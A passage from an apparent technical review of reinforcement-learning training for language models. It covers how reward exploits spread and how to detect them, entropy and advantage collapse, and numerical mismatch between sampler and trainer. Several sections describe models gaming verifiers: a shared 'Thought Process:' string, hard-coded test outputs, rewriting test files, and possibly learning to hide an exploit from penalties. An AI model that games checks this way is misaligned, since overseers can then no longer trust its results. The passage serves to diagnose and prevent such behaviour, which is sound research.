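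False alarms are also possible, because a model that knows an easy answer immediately but keeps reasoning will have a high score, as will one that can guess from a few multiple-choice options. The experimenters suggest checking for such inflation on clean problems. Exploits can also be missed, because a starting policy that already cheats raises the threshold, and a response with no reasoning can't receive a score. The experimenters expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach the model to hide the exploit until the end of its reasoning, but they did not test this.

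### Reward spread during a takeover

If a policy rarely passes at first and then adopts an exploit that nearly always works, the pooled reward spread (measured over the whole batch) rises until half of all responses pass and then falls, assuming pass/fail scoring. The table compares such a run with one in which the model learns the task without an exploit.

| Acceptance rate | Pooled spread | Takeover: correct / exploits | Honest learning: correct / exploits |
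|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0 |

The spread is the same in both runs at every step. If a run starts above 50% acceptance, its spread only falls. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, for example, the acceptance rates imply that the pooled spread fell from 0.46 to 0.08.

Reports of ordinary training describe this decline as healthy. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of rewards on GSM8K fell from about 1.8 to 0.6, and interprets the fall as convergence on correct solutions. (The reward was not simply 0 or 1, since its standard deviation could then be at most 0.5.) On the harder MATH problems, the spread stayed high for the smaller models, which the paper interprets as guessing. Both interpretations may be right for those runs, but the spread alone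 doesn't establish either. High spread can also mean that a policy passes about half the time and has plenty to learn from.

*What Broke & Why* points out that pass/fail rewards push groups toward unanimity as a model improves, with every response to an easy prompt passing and every response to a hard one failing. It recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step. This helps to detect a lost learning signal but does not identify its cause either.

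The pooled and within-group spreads can also differ when an exploit takes over. At the 90% acceptance rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the pooled spread would be 0.30. But if the judge always gave the same verdict on the same text, it would accept every copy of "Thought Process:" on some prompts and reject every copy on others. Nearly all groups would then have zero spread.

Pass rates on individual prompts may be more useful, because an exploit that works on every prompt makes them depend less on difficulty. For example, if a policy solves its easy prompts 90% of the time and its hard ones 10% of the time, and then starts using an exploit that always passes in three quarters of its responses to every prompt, its pass rates become 97.5% and 77.5%. Honest learning can also narrow the gap, so a narrower gap is only a reason to investigate further. A sudden rise on problems that engineers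 believe are far beyond the model's ability would be much harder to attribute to honest learning.

### Why an exploit spreads across prompts

In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, training on prompts where a wrong answer is accepted raised the probability of that answer on other prompts, while training on prompts where it is rejected lowered that probability. Their analysis also gives a condition that determines which effect is stronger.

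Under simplifying assumptions, including an equal pass rate on every prompt, the net push is upward when

u_eff > V,

where V is the policy's pass rate. The quantity u_eff is roughly the share of the model's probability for the wrong answer that falls on prompts that accept it. The exact definition also weights each prompt by how strongly its updates affect the others.

Suppose 16 of 64 prompts accept a wrong answer and the pass rate is 50%. If the model gives that answer a probability of 2% on every prompt, u_eff is 0.25 and training pushes the answer down. If the probability is instead 8% on the 16 accepting prompts and 0.5% on the rest, u_eff is 0.84 and training pushes it up. The number of verifier errors is the same in both cases. The threshold rises with the pass rate, so training can amplify a wrong answer early and suppress it later. A wrong answer accepted on every prompt has a u_eff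 of 1 and stays above the threshold until every response passes.

Li and colleagues also measured how closely the updates favoring an answer on different prompts align, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.29 when all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, but only 0.02 when each had its own. For correct answers it was 0.03, so learning one product did little to help directly with the next. With GRPO, the exploit's share of accepted responses fell by about 10 percentage points when each prompt had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 when they all shared one. The exploit began to grow instead of shrink when about 27% of the prompts shared the answer.

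The inequality covers only one way prompts affect each other, and the paper found other effects about as large. The inequality indicates a direction but cannot predict a run's final exploit rate. The experiment's responses were only two digits long, so a shared exploit was the same string on every prompt.

Some evidence suggests that the same process occurs in language models. In one of Deng and colleagues' programming setups, the model could pass by satisfying the visible examples. At first, ordinary wrong programs that passed were fairly common and programs that hard-coded the examples were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated. A plausible reason is that hard-coding, unlike an ordinary mistake, works on every problem. Their simulator also estimated how much reinforcing a hack on one prompt increased hacking on others. For one of the most influential prompts, the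 program returned the right outputs for three inputs and zero for almost everything else. These estimates come from a model fitted to the runs, since Deng and colleagues did not measure each prompt's effect separately.

An exploit that works on every prompt can make responses to different prompts more alike, and policy entropy does not measure this similarity. A simple check is to record the most common opening or complete response in each batch and how often it appears. This would have revealed the spread of "Thought Process:" without a second verifier, but would probably have missed the minus signs.

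Similar responses can still be correct, however. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), nearly all of one small model's responses began with "Unfortunately", but many were truthful. Template collapse, in which reasoning hardly depends on the prompt, can also make responses similar even when the verifier is sound.

Exploits can also spread without producing similar text. In *Countdown-Code*, models could rewrite the test file during reinforcement learning. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model hacked HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, at a rate of 38%, compared with 3% for the original model. The models cheated in a different way on HumanEval, so a search for the exploit learned in training would have missed the new one.

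## Experiments on policies that stop exploring under a sound reward

A policy's entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Convergence and exploration failure both lower it. Experiments since 2025 explain much of why entropy falls, but their results differ on how much the fall reduces accuracy.

### The fitted relation between entropy and accuracy

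Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the standard account in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, without an entropy bonus (a term in the objective that favors uncertainty) or a KL penalty. In every run, entropy fell steeply at first and kept falling toward zero, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

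They described both curves with one equation,

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is validation accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and its training data. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1, so accuracy can't exceed b − a. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 0.16 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.48 at 0.1 nats and 0.50 at zero. By the time entropy reaches 0.1 nats, only 2 points of improvement remain.

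For the Qwen2.5 models, the equation fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the 7-billion-parameter model.

A good fit doesn't show that lost entropy causes the plateau. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so an equation linking them could fit well even if something else slowed both, such as a shortage of problems at the right difficulty. Cui and colleagues also caution that other groups, using different models or responses from other policies, saw different entropy patterns.

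### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a logit, a raw score that a formula called the softmax converts into a probability. If an update changes the logits by Δz, entropy at that position changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is a token's probability and the covariance runs over the tokens the policy might sample. Entropy therefore falls when the update mainly raises tokens that were already likely. In one form of policy-gradient training, Δz is the learning rate η times the token's advantage A, so the change is −η·Cov(log π, A).

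Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, where the likely token earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The covariance between log-probability and reward is 0.9 × 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.198. At a learning rate of 0.1, one update lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats. If the unlikely token earns the reward instead, entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy keeps rising until that token reaches a probability of 0.5, after which further training lowers it.

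Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter model. It stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier prompts, where the model's likely answers were more often right. A sound reward thus lowers entropy fastest on the prompts the model already answers well.

The same equation applies to exploits. Rewarding a common exploit lowers entropy, but rewarding a rare one raises it at first, just as rewarding a rare correct answer does. The direction of the entropy curve therefore doesn't distinguish exploits from correct answers.

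*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* divides the tokens in a batch into four cases, and the overall curve depends on which of them dominate:

| | In an accepted response | In a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The same paper found that Cui and colleagues' estimate hardly predicts entropy change at individual tokens, with a correlation of at most 0.05 between the estimate and the measured change in three models. A formula that also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position had correlations of 0.39 to 0.42. Yet *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that, excluding training failures, covariance correctly predicted the direction of entropy change between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases.

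These results are compatible because the tests differed. The first compared an estimate based on advantages with the size of the entropy change at each token. The second used the logit changes over the whole vocabulary and predicted only whether average entropy would rise or fall. The 95.5% figure is also weaker evidence if entropy nearly always fell, because always predicting a fall would then score well too.

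Cui and colleagues used the covariance to design two remedies. Clip-Cov blocks the gradient from a small random selection of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty on the tokens with the highest covariance. The documentation of the training library verl gives the results in verl's *Recipe* (2025):

| Training method | 7B model, seven-benchmark average | 32B model, seven-benchmark average | 32B model, AIME 2024 |
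|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

AIME is a competition mathematics exam. When entropy under GRPO had leveled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher, and the responses of the model trained with KL-Cov were getting steadily longer.

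The comparison with GRPO is better evidence of exploration failure than the fitted curve. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 6.4 points on average when only the update rule changed, so its plateau under GRPO was premature. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2.0 points, so its plateau may have been closer to a real limit.

### Clipping, repeated updates and training data

Clipping affects entropy because it restricts unlikely tokens most. The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the token's old probability, so a token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. The upper limit therefore curbs increases in entropy, mainly by restricting how much more likely rare tokens in accepted responses can become, and the lower limit curbs decreases in entropy, mainly by restricting how much less likely rare tokens in rejected responses can become.

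Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. When they raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. Lowering the lower limit to 0.72 produced the worst collapse, and raising it to 0.88 made the collapse milder. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern after removing each limit.

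Changing one optimizer setting can reverse the entropy curve even when the verifier stays the same, so a minimum healthy entropy chosen for one setup may be wrong for another.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of clipping from that of learning by assigning rewards of 0 or 1 at random. These rewards contain no information about correctness, so the covariance formula predicts no average change in entropy. But the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, so the runs that lost entropy did not do better.

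The paper concludes that lower entropy doesn't improve performance by itself, because concentrating on likely answers helps only if those answers are mostly right. On harder competition problems, the same model's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without improving much, while two stronger models improved early on. Random rewards are an artificial case, but they show that the optimizer can narrow a policy even when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct.

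Jin and colleagues also varied how many updates the trainer made from each batch of responses. After the first update, the remaining responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Making two or four updates instead of one made entropy change faster in whichever direction it was already moving. It also raised the training reward, but average accuracy on the mathematics test sets improved by less than one point, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

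Jin and colleagues suggest that this combination of falling entropy, rising training reward and nearly flat test accuracy reflects overfitting, though it is easy to mistake for an exploit.

Less varied training data also lowered entropy, but it did not always lower accuracy. A model trained on about 600 problems performed roughly as well as one trained on about 17,000.

### Entropy and accuracy can separate

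Under Cui and colleagues' equation, accuracy stays constant if entropy does. Jin and colleagues tested this with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped and then stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and overtook that of the run without the bonus. The equation therefore describes training without entropy control, and accuracy can improve without a lasting fall in entropy.

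The correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied widely by benchmark. Entropy's correlation with average accuracy over 64 attempts was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, +0.42 on AIME 2024, and between −0.15 and +0.09 on four other mathematics sets. Its correlation with solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts was positive on all five mathematics sets, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59. In mathematics, entropy seems more closely related to the range of problems a policy can sometimes solve than to its average accuracy.

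*Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested six training methods at two model sizes, with one run of each. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy despite one of the lowest final entropies. At 7 billion, KL-Cov was best.

A rise in the share of successful responses can explain some of the fall in entropy. In all 12 of the paper's comparisons, failed responses had higher average token entropy than successful ones. Suppose successful responses average 0.2 nats and failed ones 0.4. If the pass rate rises from 30% to 80%, overall entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.24 nats, even though the average for each kind of response stays the same.

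Logging entropy separately for accepted and rejected responses would reveal this effect. It would not reveal an exploit, because the training verifier determines which responses are accepted.

Entropy can also fall among correct responses because the model uses fewer wordings or because it uses fewer strategies. To separate these causes, the paper groups correct responses by strategy and calculates the effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the strategy frequencies. Four equally common strategies give 4. If one strategy accounts for 97% of the responses and three others for 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2. Every trained model with enough data to measure this had lost some variety of strategy. The analysis linking this variety to success over 64 attempts was only exploratory.

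### Unanimous groups can stop learning at any entropy

A policy can stop learning while its responses are still varied. If eight different answers to a problem are all wrong, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, which is called advantage collapse. Entropy can also collapse when every group has a learning signal. Cui and colleagues discarded groups with identical rewards before each update, and entropy still fell toward zero.

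He and colleagues measure the problem with the advantage collapse rate,

ACR = (number of groups with reward spread below τ) / (number of groups in the batch),

where τ is a tiny threshold, typically 10⁻⁶, that allows for rounding. With pass/fail rewards, the rate is simply the fraction of unanimous groups.

Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final MATH-500 accuracy. The fitted line was

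final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR.

A rate of 0.2 predicts 45.5% accuracy, and a rate of 0.6 predicts 33.6%. However, a small model given hard problems tends to have many unanimous groups and low final accuracy, whatever happens in training. The line may therefore be useful for predicting final accuracy without showing how much the collapse itself lowers it.

He and colleagues also tried to recover the missing signal by adding imaginary rewards to unanimous groups when computing the mean and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group, the added rewards raise the mean above 0, so every response gets a negative advantage and the policy moves away from what it tried. In an all-correct group, they lower the mean below 1, so every response gets a positive advantage.

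Under GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got every answer wrong in 24.8% of groups and every answer right in 15.2%. Treating only the all-wrong groups raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%, treating only the all-correct groups raised it to 60.8%, and treating both raised it to 67.2%. The model could therefore learn more from the same problems than it did under ordinary GRPO.

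If all responses in a group get the same reward and the run uses a KL penalty, the penalty is the only term left in the update, so it pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show this in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*. They trained an agent to operate a phone, where the reward for actions such as pressing "back" is close to pass/fail. During training, the share of responses with an advantage near zero rose from 14% to 48%.

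Methods that protect entropy can also fail once the learning signal is gone. In the Clip-Cov run whose responses hit the token limit, most updates around the failure had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for the covariance rule to act on.

Plotting each group's mean reward against its spread shows where the learning signal was lost. With pass/fail rewards, the mean determines the spread, so every point lies on an arch. Groups of eight can occupy only nine positions on it.

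| Position on the arch | Passes out of 8 | Mean | Spread | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot | 0 | 0 | 0 | The problem is too hard, the policy has narrowed onto a wrong answer, or the verifier rejects correct ones |
| Left side | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | The policy has found a rare solution or a rare exploit |
| Top | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The policy passes about half the time |
| Right foot | 8 | 1 | 0 | The policy has mastered the problem or found a reliable exploit |

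The arch's shape follows from arithmetic, so the useful information is how many groups sit at each position and how individual prompts move over time. Under a sound verifier, a prompt that moves from the middle to the left foot, where every attempt fails, is especially interesting. Its earlier passes show that the policy could once solve it, which a single snapshot of an all-wrong group can't show. One all-wrong group isn't enough to conclude that the policy has lost this ability, because a policy with a 3/8 chance of passing each attempt will still fail all eight 2.3% of the time.

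### Telling convergence from premature narrowing

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, built an automatic test for premature narrowing. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images, taking up to 75 turns to answer a question. A language model graded each final answer from 0 to 1. Falling entropy alone does not trigger their rule, which requires two conditions to hold for several checks in a row:

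H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H

|ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

Here H̄ and ā are the moving averages of entropy and the answer score at update u, w is the length of the window, and the two δ values are tolerances. The rule detects a sharp fall in entropy with no change in the answer score. It uses only the answer score because bonuses and penalties for the agent's behavior could hide a plateau.

When the rule is triggered, the trainer restores the policy and the optimizer from a checkpoint before the collapse, then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate lowered from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. In the reported run, training resumed from step 20 and entropy eventually recovered. The policy drifted from its reference model more slowly, and validation scores were higher than in the original continuation.

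The recovery suggests that the first plateau was premature. But this was a single rollback, and it changed two settings at once, so it doesn't show whether the entropy bonus or the lower learning rate caused the recovery.

A saturated exploit would also trigger this rule. Once nearly every response uses the exploit, the training judge's score stays flat near its maximum, and entropy can keep falling as the policy settles on one form of the exploit. A policy that had mastered the task could trigger the rule too. Rolling back would not fix a flawed judge, and the resumed policy could find the exploit again.

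The rollback is more useful for diagnosing a problem than for detecting one. If the resumed run earns higher scores from a held-out verifier, better responses were available and the policy had narrowed too soon. If several resumed runs with more exploration end at the same level, convergence becomes more likely. If only the training judge's score improves, the policy may well be exploiting the judge.

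A test that takes less compute is to sample many responses from the current policy and from an earlier checkpoint. Problems that the earlier policy sometimes solved and the current one never solves are evidence of lost solutions. *What Broke & Why* recommends reading entropy together with validation scores. Some of its low-entropy runs were improving, while one with higher entropy had erratic accuracy. Numerical faults can also raise entropy, so a rise doesn't always mean renewed exploration.

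### Template collapse and mutual information

In template collapse, reasoning ignores the prompt while entropy holds steady. Wang and colleagues explain why entropy misses it by splitting the total variety of reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. Policy entropy reflects H(Z | X), the variety among responses to one prompt. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt.

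Suppose a batch has eight prompts, and for each one the policy chooses between two lines of reasoning with equal probability. If every prompt has its own two, H(Z | X) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the mutual information is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If all eight prompts come to share the same two, the mutual information falls to zero, but H(Z | X) is still 0.69 nats, so the entropy curve would show no change.

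| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to one prompt vary | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Responses to one prompt are nearly identical | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Calculating mutual information exactly is impractical for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the training batch:

1. Take each piece of reasoning and compute how likely the model would be to write it after its own prompt.
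2. Compute the same likelihood after every other prompt in the batch.
3. Record how often the true prompt gives the highest likelihood.

With 64 prompts, random guessing would pick the true prompt 1.56% of the time, so a score near that level indicates template collapse. A second version calculates, per token, the log-likelihood of the reasoning under the true prompt minus the log of its average likelihood across all the prompts. This difference approaches zero as the reasoning depends less on the prompt. Neither version needs a second model or correctness labels.

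Low reward variance appears to be one cause of template collapse. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradients from each group. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. When most prompts have low variance, the KL and entropy terms dominate the update, and they push the policy in much the same way for every prompt.

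One remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance at each step and train only on the highest-ranked ones. This made reasoning depend more on the prompt and improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming. These results also suggest that rescuing a run with a stronger entropy bonus is risky, because the bonus could keep entropy high without restoring reasoning about the task.

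Mutual information between prompts and responses doesn't measure correctness. An exploit that gives every prompt the same response, such as "Thought Process:", would drive it to zero, and so would low-entropy collapse under a sound verifier. An exploit that copies a different hint from each prompt could keep it high.

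## Experiments on numerical and optimizer instability

Training can break down even with a sound verifier and a policy that still explores, if the software computes the wrong updates. Most experiments here concern sampler–trainer mismatch, in which the program that generates responses (the sampler) and the one that computes updates (the trainer) assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' stability threshold concerns responses from an outdated policy, whereas sampler–trainer mismatch exists even when both programs use the same weights.

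### How the mismatch corrupts the importance ratio

Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Starting at 1 and adding 0.003 twice gives 1, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078.

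The sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel, so they add the same numbers in different orders and can end up with different rounding errors. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a small rounding difference can change which ones are used.

These differences corrupt the importance ratio, which corrects for the difference between the policy that generated a response and the policy being updated. Write μ for a token's probability in the sampler, π_old for its probability in the trainer with the same weights, and π_new for its probability in the trainer after some updates. The correct ratio has two factors:

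π_new/μ = (π_new/π_old) × (π_old/μ).

Standard GRPO uses only the ratio π_new/π_old, which is correct only if the sampler and trainer assign tokens the same probabilities. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.01. Before any update, GRPO's ratio is 1, but the correct ratio is 0.02, so the token gets 50 times the weight it should. Clipping doesn't correct this because it acts only on π_new/π_old.

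Small errors can also compound. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% below the sampler's on every token, the ratio is 0.37 for a 1,000-token response and 0.0003 for an 8,000-token response. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the mismatch grew with response length in BF16, whereas errors in random directions would largely cancel. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16, another 16-bit format, which has finer steps but a narrower range.

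Two common repairs multiply the update by the missing factor, π_old/μ. Truncated importance sampling caps this factor at a limit such as 2 or 3. Masked importance sampling discards the token or response when the factor exceeds the limit. Both leave some bias.

### The order of events in a collapse

In published reports of collapse, the mismatch and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) usually rise, entropy jumps, and the reward falls. These changes often overlap, so their order may be unclear from a log.

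To rule out impossible problems as an explanation for failure, Qi and colleagues built their test from 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 20–80% of 40 attempts. A reliable training method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries.

| Number format and method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
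|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, truncated correction for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, masked correction for each response | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16, basic policy gradient with importance ratios | 99% | Stable |

In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities grew before the collapse. Some tokens eventually had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, even though both used the same weights.

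The best evidence about the cause comes from a run that changed only the sampler, from BF16 to 32-bit numbers. Training stayed in BF16, and the collapse disappeared. The verifier, problems and update rule were the same, so they can't have been enough to cause the collapse on their own. Before training, the model scored between 50% and 52% on a set of competition problems in all three formats, so higher precision didn't simply make it better at mathematics. Generation took nearly three times as long with the 32-bit sampler.

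A few tokens may be enough to start a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's image understanding. In the responses that caused trouble, a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but only about 0.01 in the trainer. For the other tokens in the same response, the sampler and trainer probabilities differed by about 0.001 on average. The faulty token was usually noise, and the text after it built on the error. If such a response still earned a reward, training would make the noise more likely, which would raise entropy and produce more noisy responses.

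Truncated and masked importance sampling delayed the jump in entropy by only a few steps, possibly because a correction for each token reduces the weight of the faulty token but not of the text that follows it, on which the two programs may agree well. Averaging over the response also makes the fault hard to detect. In a 1,000-token response, a single ratio of 0.02 lowers the geometric mean only to 0.996. The LongCat team instead discarded any response in which a single token's two probabilities differed by more than a set amount, as well as responses with unusually high entropy for their batch.

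Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 mathematics problems. The mismatch rose sharply and validation accuracy collapsed at about the same time, near step 300, while the gradient norm climbed. They made only one update per batch, so outdated responses can't explain the failure. Cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 suppressed both the mismatch and the collapse.

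Their explanation is that the gradient had become mostly noise. Progress per step shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, but the harm from noise per step shrinks with the square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same progress takes about ten times as many steps, but the total harm from noise is about a tenth as large.

Response length was an earlier warning sign in these runs. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. They used the timing of the surge in length to decide how often to halve the learning rate. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 110. Halving the rate every 204 steps prevented the collapse, but every 250 steps only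 delayed it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best.

The resulting rule, an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, is based on two closely related models. Responses can also lengthen because a model is learning to reason more thoroughly, so a length surge is a good reason to check the mismatch but weak evidence of a fault by itself.

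A successful exploit keeps the training reward high, whereas a numerical collapse usually lowers both the training reward and the held-out verifier's score. A harder batch of problems can also lower both, so a drop on a fixed set of problems is better evidence of collapse.

### Rounding errors or oversized updates

Qi and colleagues call numerical precision the root cause. Zhang and colleagues disagree because their FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had, and their learning-rate schedule stabilized it.

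| | Precision explanation | Optimization explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed cause | Coarse rounding makes the two programs disagree | Noisy updates move the weights to where rounding errors have larger effects |
| Best evidence | A more precise sampler stopped a collapse | A lower learning rate suppressed the mismatch |
| Hardest result to explain | A run in FP16 still collapsed | Higher precision stabilized runs at the same learning rate |
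| Remedy | FP16 or a more precise sampler | A lower learning rate before the collapse |

Both explanations can be right, because the mismatch depends on the size of the rounding errors and on how strongly the network amplifies them. FP16 makes the errors smaller, while a lower learning rate may keep the weights away from regions where amplification is strong. Stronger amplification as the weights change would explain why the mismatch grows during training even though the number format stays the same. If so, FP16 should help in most runs but not guarantee stability.

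The precision experiments give stronger evidence that mismatch causes collapse than the learning-rate experiments do, because changing the sampler's precision doesn't change the update rule. Changing the learning rate affects everything the model learns, including how quickly it reaches any unstable region. FP16 also helped in a wider range of experiments. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was also more stable in FP16. FP16 is probably the better remedy to try first, although very large models could overflow because its largest value is only about 66,000.

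### A numerical fault that looks like exploration failure

Rounding can also lower entropy. Common training software rounds each log-probability to BF16 before calculating π_new/π_old. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that this rounding biases the ratio upward on average. They also found that it makes tokens hit the upper clipping limit more often, and the lower limit less often, than with full precision. Both changes push entropy down, because clipping at the upper limit restrains increases in entropy, while clipping at the lower limit restrains decreases.

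The average bias seems too small to explain much of this by itself. For a token with a probability of 0.25%, rounding can change an individual ratio by about 3%, but a rough calculation puts the average bias near 0.01%. The measured change in clipping is better evidence that rounding matters in practice than the theorem is.

Petrenko and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 to preserve entropy. Entropy still collapsed with the usual number format and rounding. When they switched to FP16 and removed the extra rounding, entropy rose rapidly.

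The first curve looked like exploration failure, but both runs used the same tasks and reward. An engineer who saw only that curve might have added an entropy bonus and left the fault in place. The experiment changed two numerical settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The paper suggests that some published entropy collapses may therefore be numerical artifacts. They can't all be, because the covariance mechanism that Cui and colleagues described lowers entropy even with exact arithmetic. A simple check is to recompute the ratios for a saved batch in 32-bit precision and compare how many tokens hit each clipping limit.

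Restoring entropy doesn't always help either. In a 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO's entropy grew out of control. The best agent was trained with a simpler method, also in FP16, that made a single update per batch. This agent solved 79% of the ordinary test tasks and 71% of a harder set.

### Quantized rollouts

Some teams store the sampler's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory or generate faster, but this can enlarge the mismatch. Verma (2026) measured this effect for the key–value cache, which stores the sampler's intermediate results from earlier tokens, in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*.

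Verma allows a fast sampler to differ from the original by at most 0.05 nats per token. This difference is the KL divergence between the two versions on the same text, averaged over 100–500 prompts and counting only the tokens that the model wrote. With an 8-bit cache, a 14-billion-parameter model had a divergence of 7.61 nats, 152 times the limit. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, the two versions disagreed on about 40% of tokens. The 8-bit cache was also 3% slower in this test.

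Storing the model's *weights* in 8 bits did not cause a similar problem. Verma attributes the difference to how often the error enters the calculation. The sampler rounds the weights once, when it loads them, but it rereads the rounded cache for every new token, so errors can build up as the response grows.

This explanation is plausible, but a divergence of 7.61 nats is suspiciously large. The two versions' probabilities differed by a factor of about 2,000 per token, as a geometric average. In reports from ordinary chatbot use, which Verma also cites, models keep about 97% of their accuracy with an 8-bit cache. A faulty setting in this setup could explain the discrepancy. Verma did not train with the 8-bit cache, so the result shows a severe mismatch but doesn't show whether training would collapse.

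Speculative decoding can speed up generation without this risk. A small added component proposes several tokens and the full model checks them, which leaves the response distribution unchanged if the software implements the check correctly. It made an 80-billion-parameter model 1.27 times faster at temperature 0 and 1.18 times faster at temperature 1, which is more typical for training.

An average limit like 0.05 nats can also miss the kind of fault that the LongCat team found. For example, it would miss a case where the two programs agree on all but one token of a 1,000-token response, and that token has a probability of 0.5 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer.

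| Measure of mismatch | Value for this response |
|---|---|
| Largest difference in a token's probability, as used by the LongCat team | 0.49 |
| Difference in the response's total log-probability, as used by Zhang and colleagues | 3.9 nats |
| Average difference in log-probability per token, similar to Verma's measure | 0.004 nats |

The LongCat team counted any response with a difference above 0.4 as severely mismatched. That would include this response, even though its average difference is less than a tenth of Verma's limit. Logging both the largest and the average difference takes little extra work, because both are computed from the same token probabilities.

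### Entropy eruptions in agent training

Entropy can also jump because of how updates to different responses interact. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents to do simulated household tasks and to shop online. Entropy repeatedly shot up and subsided:

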